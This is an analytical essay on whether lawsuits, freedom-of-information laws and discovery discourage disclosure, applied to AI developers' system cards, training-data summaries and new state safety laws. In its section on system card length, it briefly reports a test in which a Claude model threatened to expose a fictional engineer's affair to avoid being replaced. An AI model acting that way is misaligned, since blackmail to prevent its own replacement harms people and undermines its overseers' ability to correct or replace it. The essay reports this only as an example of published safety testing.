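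Counting statements can also hide changes in their quality. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard studied the risk factors themselves in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016). Until 2005, companies could voluntarily include risk factors in their annual reports to gain the protection of the safe harbour. Companies with a high risk of lawsuits listed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than companies with a low risk of lawsuits. Their warnings also better predicted how risky their shares would prove to be. After the SEC made risk factors compulsory, low-risk companies improved their lists and the gap in quality narrowed, but high-risk companies' warnings no longer predicted risk better.

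The first half of that result supports the view that hostile readers improve disclosure, because the companies with the most to fear from lawsuits wrote the clearest warnings. But they wrote them under a rule that gave companies legal protection for warnings. AI developers get no comparable protection for publishing a system card, so those that fear lawsuits have less reason to make one specific. The second half is a reason not to expect too much from laws that require every developer to publish a safety report.

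### Losing money and getting hurt

Securities cases are most comparable to AI cases where the offence is a misleading reassurance, which is what the eight states accuse OpenAI of giving. The evidence from Skinner's studies is relevant there because the company can limit the damage by correcting the statement early, as in a class action. Rogers and Van Buskirk's finding probably applies too, because the lesson they describe, to say less after a lawsuit, doesn't depend on what the lawsuit was about.

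Early disclosure works much less well for injuries than for investors' losses. When a company admits that its earnings are bad, the announcement ends the harm, because the share price falls and the next buyer no longer overpays. But a chatbot that gives dangerous answers in long conversations will continue to give them after its developer admits the problem, until someone fixes it. Anyone hurt in the meantime can use the announcement as proof that the developer knew about the danger. An early warning therefore reduces what a company owes its shareholders but can increase what it owes injured users.

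Bad earnings also become public even if managers don't disclose them early. A listed company must publish its accounts every quarter, so a manager who stays quiet in February will usually have to explain in April. Staying quiet delays the news only briefly, and the consequences get worse the longer the manager waits. But a developer that finds a rare fault in a model may never have to disclose the fault, and users may never trace their injuries to it. The studies can't show what companies do when they might never have to disclose a problem.

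These researchers also didn't study whether companies stopped looking for bad news. A company can't stop calculating its earnings, because tax authorities, lenders and auditors need the figures. AI developers have more choice about safety testing, so they might respond to lawsuits by testing less, even if every study had found that lawsuits made companies publish more.

Securities law requires companies to disclose harm to other people only if it could affect the value of their shares. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of 103 risks from AI, complains that Anthropic covered the risks to its shareholders but left out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and nothing about workers losing their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for people who bear the harm but don't own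 shares. Securities law doesn't require one, and the financial loss from a single death, however well documented, may be too small to matter to investors in a company that has just sold shares worth more than $80 billion.

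## Freedom-of-information practice: records read by people they were not written for

Studies of securities lawsuits count what companies publish, so they can't show what employees stop writing down. Freedom-of-information laws provide better evidence of this because they let outsiders read documents that officials wrote for one another. American officials have worked under such a law since 1967, and Swedish officials since the eighteenth century.

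### Who may ask

Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 1966. It lets "any person", including a company or a foreigner, ask a federal agency for any of its records (Pozen and Schudson, 2018, *Introduction*). The agency has a few weeks to answer. It may withhold only material that fits one of nine exemptions, such as those for national security and personal privacy, and must normally release the rest of the document. If the requester sues, the agency has to justify what it withheld, and the judge is supposed to decide the question afresh. In practice, agencies routinely miss the deadline and many judges defer to them.

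Requesters don't have to give a reason, so an agency can't refuse a lobbyist's request because the lobbyist plans to use the file against the agency. Motive mostly affects the fees. A business pays for the time officials spend searching and reviewing, while a journalist usually pays only for copies. Someone who wants private information about another person may also have to show that the public would benefit from its release.

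FOIA's supporters expected journalists to be its main users, but journalists now make less than 3 percent of federal requests, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Returning FOIA to the Press*. Businesses make far more. *FOIA, Inc* (Kwoka, 2016) describes companies that only request federal records and resell them. Kwoka (2022) reports that commercial requesters account for 69 percent of requests at the Securities and Exchange Commission, 75 percent at the Food and Drug Administration, 79 percent at the Environmental Protection Agency and 96 percent at the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys military supplies. These agencies aren't typical, because they regularly deal with businesses. Across the government, about 54 percent of requests come from people seeking their own immigration files.

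The law professor David Pozen thinks FOIA has come to work against the people it was meant to help. Pozen (2018) says regulated firms routinely use the records, and the threat of a lawsuit over them, to slow agencies down and gain leverage. Political groups have used requests to harass climate scientists and officials who enforce labour law. Pozen's earlier article, *Freedom of Information Beyond the Freedom of Information Act*, adds that the law "saps regulatory capacity" while corporations escape similar scrutiny. For example, a chemical company can use FOIA to request the EPA's emails about its factory, but people who live beside the factory can't use it to request the company's emails.

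Michael Schudson, Pozen's co-author, disagrees. He thinks the law's value depends on whether it serves its main purposes at a reasonable cost, whoever uses it most. For example, requests from news organisations and civil liberties groups helped reveal abuses in the "war on terror". Both views may be right, since a law can expose serious wrongdoing and still waste a lot of regulators' time.

Kwoka suggests that agencies publish the records businesses request most often, so that everyone can read them at once. This would give officials more time for other requests. AI companies already publish system cards without waiting for requests.

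### Drafts and advice

Exemption 5 lets an agency withhold memos and letters within or between agencies that it could also keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. Its best-known part, the deliberative-process privilege, protects advice and opinions that officials write before a decision. Judges justify the privilege by assuming that officials will argue less frankly if they expect to see their arguments in a newspaper. The agency usually still has to release the facts in the document, along with its final decision and reasons.

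*U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021) shows how far the privilege goes. The EPA was preparing a rule on power stations' cooling-water intakes, which can kill fish and other animals. Staff at two wildlife agencies drafted opinions that the proposed rule was likely to jeopardise protected species. The EPA then changed the rule, and the agencies concluded in their final opinion that the revised version would not jeopardise them. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the drafts, but the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the government could keep them secret.

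A developer might similarly draft a system card with a bad score, fix the fault, and publish a card with a better score. But unlike a government agency, a private company has no deliberative-process privilege, so a plaintiff may be able to get the first draft in discovery. Companies therefore have a stronger reason than agencies to avoid creating such drafts.

Congress made the exemption harder to use in 2016. An agency must now reasonably foresee that releasing a record would harm an interest the exemption protects, and the privilege ends after 25 years. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the D.C. Circuit required the FBI to explain why releasing the particular records at issue would discourage candour, and did not accept general statements that it would. Developers that ask for protection because they fear a chilling effect have rarely had to give such a specific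 explanation.

### Confidential business information

Exemption 4 matters more to companies because it covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that they give to the government. For decades, judges disagreed about what "confidential" meant. In *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit chose a fairly strict test, under which an agency could withhold a company's information if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future or would substantially harm the company's competitive position.

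In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the same court relaxed the test for records submitted voluntarily. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. The institute wrote safety reports based on candid comments from plant workers and voluntarily gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which agreed to keep them private. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, which belonged to Public Citizen, asked for copies. Public Citizen is one of the groups now suing five AI developers.

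The court let the NRC withhold the reports. The judges reasoned that a company that volunteers information, unlike one forced to report, can "refuse further cooperation", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993). They therefore ruled that an agency could withhold any commercial information that a company had volunteered and did not customarily publish. This applied even though the NRC could have made the reports compulsory. Four judges dissented, partly because the rule ignored what the information was about, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).

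Public Citizen evidently obtained some of the reports anyway. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* describes how the group compared 56 of the institute's reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. Public Citizen concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems in all eight areas the institute had examined. This was a critic's reading, and the NRC may have dealt with some problems without writing about them. Outsiders couldn't have made the comparison without the secret reports, but if the court was right, regular publication might have ended the reports altogether.

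The Supreme Court replaced these tests in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial, a judge found the risk to the stores speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts.

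The Supreme Court held, six to three, that "confidential" means private. Information qualifies at least when its owner "customarily and actually" keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner does not have to prove that release would cause harm. Justice Neil Gorsuch also saw no good reason to read the word differently for voluntary and compulsory reports, so compulsory reports now get much the same protection that voluntary ones had under *Critical Mass*.

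Justice Stephen Breyer would have required "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Embarrassment would not have been enough. He objected to making FOIA unavailable "whenever government and business wish it so". Some lower-court judges have since used the 2016 requirement of foreseeable harm to restore something like his test.

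The Supreme Court left open whether information is confidential only if the government promised to keep it private. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute* tells agencies to consider whether they gave such an assurance, and accepts that an agency can imply one, for example by keeping similar records private for years. Companies normally can't call information confidential if the agency warned them that it would publish it.

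The ruling gives an AI developer a reason to be consistently secretive. Suppose two developers give a federal agency the same kind of test results. One usually publishes such results in its system cards, and the other never does. The secretive developer can easily show that it customarily keeps such results private, while the open one may have trouble doing so. Breyer's test would have reduced this advantage, because the secretive developer would also have had to show that it stood to lose business.

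### Companies that sue to stop a release

An agency can usually release an exempt record if it wants to, but it must in effect withhold confidential business information covered by Exemption 4. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such information without legal authority, and courts treat the Act as covering the same material as the exemption, according to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*.

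A company can sue to stop an agency from releasing its information under FOIA, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler sued to stop the government from releasing reports on its hiring of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA itself gave Chrysler no right to block the release, but that a court could review whether the release would break another law. Since 1987, an agency considering whether to release possibly confidential information has normally had to tell the company first and consider its objections. If the agency still decides to release the information, the company can sue before the requester sees it. McDonnell Douglas used such a suit to stop NASA from releasing prices in a contract for rocket launches.

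In the *Argus Leader* case, the department decided not to appeal, so the grocery industry's trade group, the Food Marketing Institute, appealed instead. The Supreme Court let the group continue because releasing the figures would probably cost its members some money. An AI developer could therefore fight to keep a test report secret after the agency holding it had given up. People the developer's model might harm have no equivalent right to prior notice and would often not know the report existed.

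### Do officials stop writing things down?

Britain's Freedom of Information Act took effect in 2005, and Tony Blair, the prime minister who introduced it, came to regret it. He complained that people weighing a difficult decision would become "very cautious" about what they recorded. The best-known test of this claim is Hazell, Worthy and Glover's *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government* (2010). Between January 2007 and June 2009 they interviewed officials and others, surveyed requesters, and analysed press stories and legal rulings. The Ministry of Justice, which was responsible for the Act, partly funded the study.

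The Burns Commission's *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell* (2015) records Robert Hazell's account of his team's research on the Freedom of Information Act. The possible effects were less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers, and a poorer written record. The team had asked about all three in 100 interviews for the main study and 20 for a related project. Ministers strongly believed in a chilling effect. Officials were less worried, because they knew that any particular piece of advice was unlikely to be requested. Record-keeping had got worse, but Hazell thought that tight budgets and the move to electronic records were among the causes. He had found no strong evidence that the Act was directly responsible.

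Worthy and Hazell, in *Disruptive or beneficial?*, went further in 2016 and called the chilling effect "a myth", which interviews cannot prove. In 2012, a more careful parliamentary committee had found very limited evidence of a chilling effect but accepted there might be a problem "at least of perception", according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs reject wholesale reforms to FOI regime despite "chilling effect" claims*.

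In *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, Ben Worthy (2025) took a more mixed view than before. Worthy still saw no sign of a chilling effect among ordinary officials, who expected more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. Departments had not sharply increased their use of the two exemptions that protect policy discussions. But Worthy did see signs of a chilling effect among senior politicians. In Northern Ireland, an inquiry into a badly designed heating subsidy revealed that people had deliberately left meetings unrecorded to frustrate freedom-of-information requests. During the pandemic, Vaughan Gething, then the Welsh health minister, told colleagues he was deleting their messages because "They can be captured in an FoI".

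It is hard to tell how often officials avoid keeping records, because missing records can't be counted. Suppose a department's files contain minutes of 100 meetings in one year and 80 in the year after a freedom-of-information law takes effect. The staff may have held 20 meetings without minutes, held 20 fewer meetings, or settled 20 questions by email. Asking them may not help, since people who avoid keeping records have reason to deny it, and ministers who dislike the law have reason to exaggerate the problem. Counting how often a department claims an exemption also doesn't help much, because nobody needs an exemption for an unrecorded conversation. Public inquiries can demand phones and question witnesses under oath, but they usually investigate scandals, so they can prove that deliberate gaps happen without showing how often.

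Sweden has had a similar debate about "empty archives". In 2009 the historians Kjell Östberg and Fredrik Eriksson argued that public access had encouraged Swedish politicians and officials to keep sensitive matters out of the files. This is fairly easy to do legally, because an internal draft or note generally becomes a public document only if the authority keeps it when it files the case. But Sweden first gave people a right to official documents in 1766, so historians can't compare modern files with ones from just before the law. Gaps in the archives may instead be due to telephones, informal habits or carelessness.

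The Federal Reserve is a better comparison because its staff made detailed records both before and after the rules changed. Until 1993, most members of the committee that sets American interest rates didn't know that the staff kept transcripts of their meetings. The Fed then agreed to publish the transcripts after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. In a 2018 study, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to identify the topics each member had discussed. They focused on newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations. After the change, these members came better prepared, raising more topics and citing more figures, but they also conformed more when the committee discussed what to do. The researchers thought the better preparation mattered more.

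If developers respond the same way, hostile readers could make a system card more thorough about measurements and less frank about staff disagreements. But unlike the Fed's members, who couldn't stop the recording, an AI company can decide not to write something down.

The British findings may also understate the risk for AI companies. Civil servants rarely cost their department millions in damages by writing a frank memo, and they have a duty to keep proper records. The lawyers in the cybersecurity interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues faced the opposite incentives, because a written report could help a plaintiff and a missing one seldom got anyone into trouble. If that difference explains the results, regulators could make developers behave more like the civil servants by punishing them for missing records.

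### A face-recognition assessment in court

South Wales Police lost a court case because it had not examined its own facial recognition system closely enough. The system scanned the faces of people in public places and compared them with a list of wanted people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed the police had scanned his face near a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. He sued and lost at first, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*.

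The judges objected mainly that the rules left individual officers too much choice about whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The same flaw undermined the force's data protection impact assessment, which the law requires before a risky use of personal data. Because the police had wrongly assumed that their rules protected people's privacy well enough, the assessment did not deal properly with the risks to the people they scanned or with how to reduce them.

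The court's third finding was that the force had never done enough to check whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than others. Public bodies in Britain must consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges understood why, but held that this didn't excuse the police from their own duty.

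He didn't win on every point, as the court thought the police use of the cameras on those two occasions was proportionate because the effect on him was so small. The police later resumed using the technology under revised policies, and the National Physical Laboratory tested how accurately the software recognised people from different groups.

The new tests addressed the question that the police had neglected, so Bridges did more than force them to improve their paperwork. The case is good evidence that a hostile reader can encourage more testing if the law already requires an assessment. Without that duty, a force that had written nothing would have given Bridges less to criticise. British and EU data protection law can also require companies to write impact assessments, but the equality duty behind the bias finding applies to public bodies and others carrying out public functions. A developer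 selling a chatbot to the public would not normally have that duty.

### What developers file with governments

FOIA applies to federal agencies, not to private companies, Congress or the courts. A requester can't use it to demand internal test results from OpenAI, and can get only the records about a developer that an agency holds, such as a contract, an email or a report the developer has filed. States have their own public-records laws, but the new AI safety laws exempt many filings from them.

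| Filing | Public access on request |
|---|---|
| Serious incident report to California under SB 53 | Exempt, though the state must publish anonymised, combined information every year from 2027 |
| Summary for California of catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models | Exempt |
| Employee's report to California under SB 53's whistleblower rules | Exempt |
| Summary of catastrophic risks for New York under the RAISE Act | Confidential |
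| Serious incident report to New York | Apparently exempt, as in California |
| Model documentation or incident report to the EU's AI Office | Possible in principle, with broad exceptions |
| Test results that a developer volunteers to a federal agency | Probably exempt if the developer keeps them private and the agency promised secrecy |

These exemptions don't cover the frameworks and transparency reports that developers must publish, and they restrict only what the government gives to the public. California may pass incident reports to other agencies, and a plaintiff can ask the developer for its copy in discovery, unless another law prevents it.

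EU rules are slightly more favorable to outsiders who want these records. People who live in the EU can ask the European Commission for documents it holds, including those it received from companies. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission can also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or undermine an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. FOIA in the United States has no general exception of this kind. In the EU, a journalist who asked for the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission's AI Office could argue that the public needs to know about escaped agents, but would probably lose while the Commission was still considering whether to investigate.

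California's exemption goes further than the reasoning in *Critical Mass* justifies. The D.C. Circuit protected the nuclear reports because the industry could have stopped sending them, but a developer can't lawfully stop sending reports that SB 53 requires. A better argument for secrecy is that a developer can obey the law and still write vaguely if its reports will be public, as the cybersecurity lawyers did. But if the report is secret, only the state can tell whether it is vague. Public Citizen could criticise the NRC's inspections because it could compare them with the industry's reports. Someone who wants to check California's response to an AI incident will have only the anonymised annual summary, unless the developer or a victim has published more.

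## Whether AI developers now publish less

Outsiders still learn about an AI model mostly from what its developer chooses to publish. Developers have become much more secretive about training data, and copyright lawyers have quoted what they did publish. The dates only partly support the idea that the lawyers caused the secrecy. But some developers now publish far more about safety than they used to.

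### Books3 and the two LLaMA papers

In February 2023 Meta published a paper on LLaMA, its first major language model, with a table of seven data sources. Books made up 4.5 percent of the training mix. Some were out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, and the rest came from a public dataset called Books3. The researchers who released Books3 as part of a larger collection had written openly that it was copied from Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated books.

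On 7 July the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta for copyright infringement. Their lawyers quoted the LLaMA paper's mention of the Books3 dataset, traced Books3 to Bibliotik, and alleged that many of their clients' books were in a dataset that Meta had "admitted" using. If the paper hadn't named Books3, they would have had little to allege about Meta's data before discovery.

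Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. In the accompanying paper, Meta gave the amount of training data, two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but described the sources only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excluded data from Meta's products. A year later, in the Llama 3 paper, Meta mentioned "a variety of data sources".

The lawsuit probably did not cause the vaguer wording, because it came only 11 days before Llama 2. Meta had been training the model since January and had probably written most of the paper by July. An earlier fear of being sued is a plausible explanation, since programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images had sued the makers of image generators early in 2023. Meta also had a commercial reason to say less. It had offered the first LLaMA only to researchers, but it let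 businesses use Llama 2, so the recipe was now worth more to competitors.

Better evidence came out in discovery. In an internal email about Llama 3, a Meta product director set conditions for training on Library Genesis, or LibGen, another collection of pirated books. Under these conditions, Meta would remove files clearly marked as pirated and "would not disclose use of Libgen datasets". Another internal document included a warning that press coverage of a dataset Meta knew to be pirated could weaken its position with regulators. Meta asked the court to keep such material sealed. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to protect business information from competitors.

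The email is the clearest proof so far that an AI developer hid something because of how hostile readers would use it. But Meta hid conduct that its own staff considered legally doubtful, which a company would have reason to hide under almost any disclosure rule. The email is weaker evidence about whether a developer would hide a bad result from an honest safety test.

Meta's original candour has also hurt it less than one might expect. In June 2025 Chhabria ruled that training on these authors' books was fair use, mainly because they had not shown that it harmed the market for their work. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors have asked him for permission to appeal.

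### GPT-4 and a list of subreddits

OpenAI stopped describing its data before any author had sued it. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five datasets and their sizes, including two collections of books identified only as Books1 and Books2. In the GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that competition was then the more important reason.

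In June 2023, the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI, and their lawyers drew on the old GPT-3 table, which gave the size of the Books2 dataset but not its source. From that size they estimated that Books2 held about 294,000 titles, then argued that only pirate libraries had ever offered so many. The size alone was therefore enough to support an allegation. But OpenAI had stopped publishing such details three months earlier, so this lawsuit could not have prompted the change.

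OpenAI was already a defendant in the programmers' lawsuit, so it may have been worried about copyright too. It was unlikely to give that as its reason, because courts and customers accept that a company has trade secrets, while citing the risk of a lawsuit would sound like an admission of wrongdoing. Developers' stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of their motives, and what they withhold is better evidence. OpenAI also withheld details of its hardware and computing power, which would be very useful to Google but wouldn't help a novelist sue over copyright. Competition probably explains most of OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4.

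Anthropic's omissions follow a similar pattern. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models assessed developers against 100 questions for a 2025 survey. Their *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic declined to name its largest public datasets "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". The company gave the same reason for withholding the amount of data and the mix of languages, though neither fact would help an author much in a lawsuit against it.

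Anthropic also refused to name the sources that it licenses, adding that doing so wouldn't necessarily make development more responsible. Fear of copyright lawsuits could still explain this refusal, even though a company that pays for data has permission to use it. A list of paid licences could help other copyright owners show that a market for such licences exists, which weakens a defence of fair use. The test therefore doesn't separate the two motives for this item.

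Plaintiffs can find useful admissions in documents not written as disclosures. When Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, its lawyers cited a 2021 research paper that Amodei co-wrote. In it, Anthropic's researchers listed subreddits (Reddit's discussion forums) that they considered good sources of text on subjects such as gardening, history and relationship advice. Reddit accuses Anthropic of taking users' posts without a licence and in breach of Reddit's terms, so the list helps to show that Anthropic wanted Reddit's material in particular.

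Anthropic was already vague about its training data when Reddit sued. The Claude 4 system card, published a few weeks earlier, described a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, third-party material, work by paid contractors, conversations from consenting users, and data Anthropic had generated itself. If the lawsuit discourages disclosure, the effect is more likely to appear in Anthropic's research papers, where the company could easily leave out a detail about one forum or dataset without anyone noticing.

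### xAI v. Bonta and the California summaries

California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, ought to have reversed some of this decline. The summaries must cover 12 topics, including who owns the datasets and when the developer collected them. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models released since 2022.

Most of the large developers disclosed very little to comply. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three statements and finds Anthropic's the most detailed. It attempts every topic and gives some information on how the company acquires and processes data. OpenAI named only broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google covered all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube, in one brief statement, though it acknowledged that its datasets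 may include copyrighted material and personal information. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three statements is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or privacy.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it began collecting data around 2018. A good summary might give an illustrator a source and a range of dates to check when trying to find out whether a model learned from a particular drawing, but California's law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Kadrey's lawyers needed only the name of one dataset, but a developer that writes "publicly available data" doesn't name any.

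Fear of copyright lawyers may explain the wording, but the legislature also made it possible. The first version of the bill called for "a description" of the data. After industry groups objected that this was vague and would expose trade secrets, legislators changed it to "a high-level summary". They later let developers give the number of data points as a range and limited the law to generative AI. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. Even a developer with no fear of lawsuits might have written two paragraphs, because that seemed to be enough.

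xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary of its own the next day. It makes three arguments: that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, that it compels speech, and that it is too vague to obey. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes its claim that the datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public". In its latest brief, xAI says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. The company's stated fear is therefore of competitors, not of authors.

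Judge Jesus Bernal, who refused to suspend the law in March 2026, wasn't convinced by xAI's trade-secret argument. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had described how datasets in general can be valuable, but had not alleged that its own were unusual in size, source or preparation. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI may be able to fix the argument by giving the court specific facts, probably under seal.

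The vague summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic are also a problem for xAI. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that both companies complied without apparent difficulty. If California accepts their summaries, xAI will have trouble arguing that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable. But the vagueness also weakens the state's case, because the state has to show that the summaries help people choose between AI systems, and few people could choose between two systems that both learned from "publicly available data".

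xAI came closest to winning on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which a state can regulate if the rule directly advances a substantial interest and doesn't go further than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no customer could use the information, but thought the evidence on whether the law went too far was still thin. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI.

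If xAI wins its case against California broadly, developers could again choose whether to publish safety reports that they now have to publish. Sokhansanj warns that if courts accept xAI's arguments about speech, much of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be in doubt. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that supports California and argues that courts should apply a less strict test to laws requiring accurate information about a product.

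### Three years of transparency scores

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), for which Stanford questioned Anthropic, is the best-known attempt to measure openness across the industry. It was meant to encourage developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, to share more. Each company gets one point for each of 100 items that it discloses adequately. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

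The fall of 17 points is less dramatic than it looks because the scoring changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 100 items, of which 55 are new and only nine are unchanged. The researchers also made many items stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying that its model could generate text, but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained.

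The 2024 and 2025 editions also covered different sets of companies, 14 in the first and 13 in the second, with nine in both. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell six points, from 55 to 49, and the harder questions might account for the whole drop.

The way the researchers collected information may have affected the scores as much as the questions did. In 2023 they searched for it themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company published new facts in its report, which caused much of that year's improvement. In 2025 only 30 percent of the companies they contacted agreed to write one, down from 74 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had to compile six reports themselves, with help from an AI agent. Some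 companies therefore scored lower partly because they had stopped answering questions, which also reduces disclosure but is different from deleting facts from a system card.

Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
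| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The scores only partly fit the idea that lawsuits make companies secretive. Meta and OpenAI led this group in 2023 and came last in 2025, after copyright owners had sued both early and repeatedly. But copyright owners had also sued Anthropic and Google, whose scores hardly fell, and Anthropic had just agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. xAI got no points for describing how it acquires data, although authors didn't sue it over training data until December 2025.

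Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that investment in computing has made hardware a competitive secret. Neither pressure explains why some companies disclose so much more than others. IBM earned all 34 points for the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM also published the cost of building its model, about $10 million. It sells to businesses, as do the other two top scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs. These customers probably ask where the data came from because they could be sued too, so the threat of copyright lawsuits may give a company like IBM a reason to publish more.

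Some companies gave more ordinary reasons for not taking part. One said its team was too busy to write a report, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Companies often cite security as a reason for withholding particular facts, but they seem to apply it flexibly. Anthropic and Google both cited it for some items, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that item.

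An item that a company disclosed one year and withheld the next is better evidence of a decline than any average. AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025. Fewer companies now describe the stages of training. People who sue AI companies have little use for this information, so companies probably did not withhold it for fear that it would be used against them.

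The safety scores are more relevant to the lawsuits over deaths. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of risks when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that good test results help to sell a model, while reporting risks could bring lawsuits. All 13 published their terms of use, which can help a developer defend itself in court.

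This fits the theory of a chilling effect, but the same scores contain a strong counterexample. OpenAI earned 8 percent of the points for describing how it acquires data, 60 percent for risks and 80 percent for the safeguards it builds into its models. Meta earned 33, 20 and 0 percent in the same categories. If legal danger were the main influence on what developers say about risk, OpenAI should be among those that say the least.

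The 2025 scores can't show how developers have reacted to the Raine family's lawsuit. The researchers assessed each company's leading model as of May 2025, three months before the family sued.

### Late cards and long cards

Individual releases, like the scores, show that some developers were careless about safety documents before they had much reason to fear them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and didn't publish a model card until August. All this happened before the Raine lawsuit. The rush to release models is a likelier cause than legal risk, since a company that waits for its safety staff to finish writing may lose several weeks to a competitor.

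Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer lawfully publish its report weeks after releasing a new frontier model. It can still write a short report, or argue that a model like GPT-4.1 doesn't count as new.

Anthropic, by contrast, has published more. Its card for Claude 3, in March 2024, was about 40 pages long, the Claude 4 card of May 2025 was about 120, and the Claude Opus 4.6 card of February 2026 was more than 200. The cards gave hostile readers plenty of material. The Claude 4 card described a test in which the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Newspapers around the world reported it, often without explaining that the engineer was fictional, but Anthropic continued to publish results of this kind.

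The length of a system card is a poor measure of candour, and Anthropic had other reasons to write longer ones. Its models could do more, so there was more to test. It also markets itself as the careful developer, so a long card is partly advertising.

A better sign is whether a developer keeps publishing a test's results after someone has used them against the company. The Raine family's lawyers built part of their case on OpenAI's self-harm scores in August 2025. OpenAI still published those scores for GPT-5.3 Instant the following March, even though the new model did worse than the old one. SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to publish them, but the company may have judged that dropping them would look worse. If so, hostile readers would have helped keep the scores public, though this is only one company and one set of tests.

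Redaction is a subtler way to publish less. SB 53 doesn't allow developers to remove a passage because a plaintiff might quote it. But outsiders can't see the removed text, so they have to trust the developer's description of it, and "trade secret" could cover a great deal.

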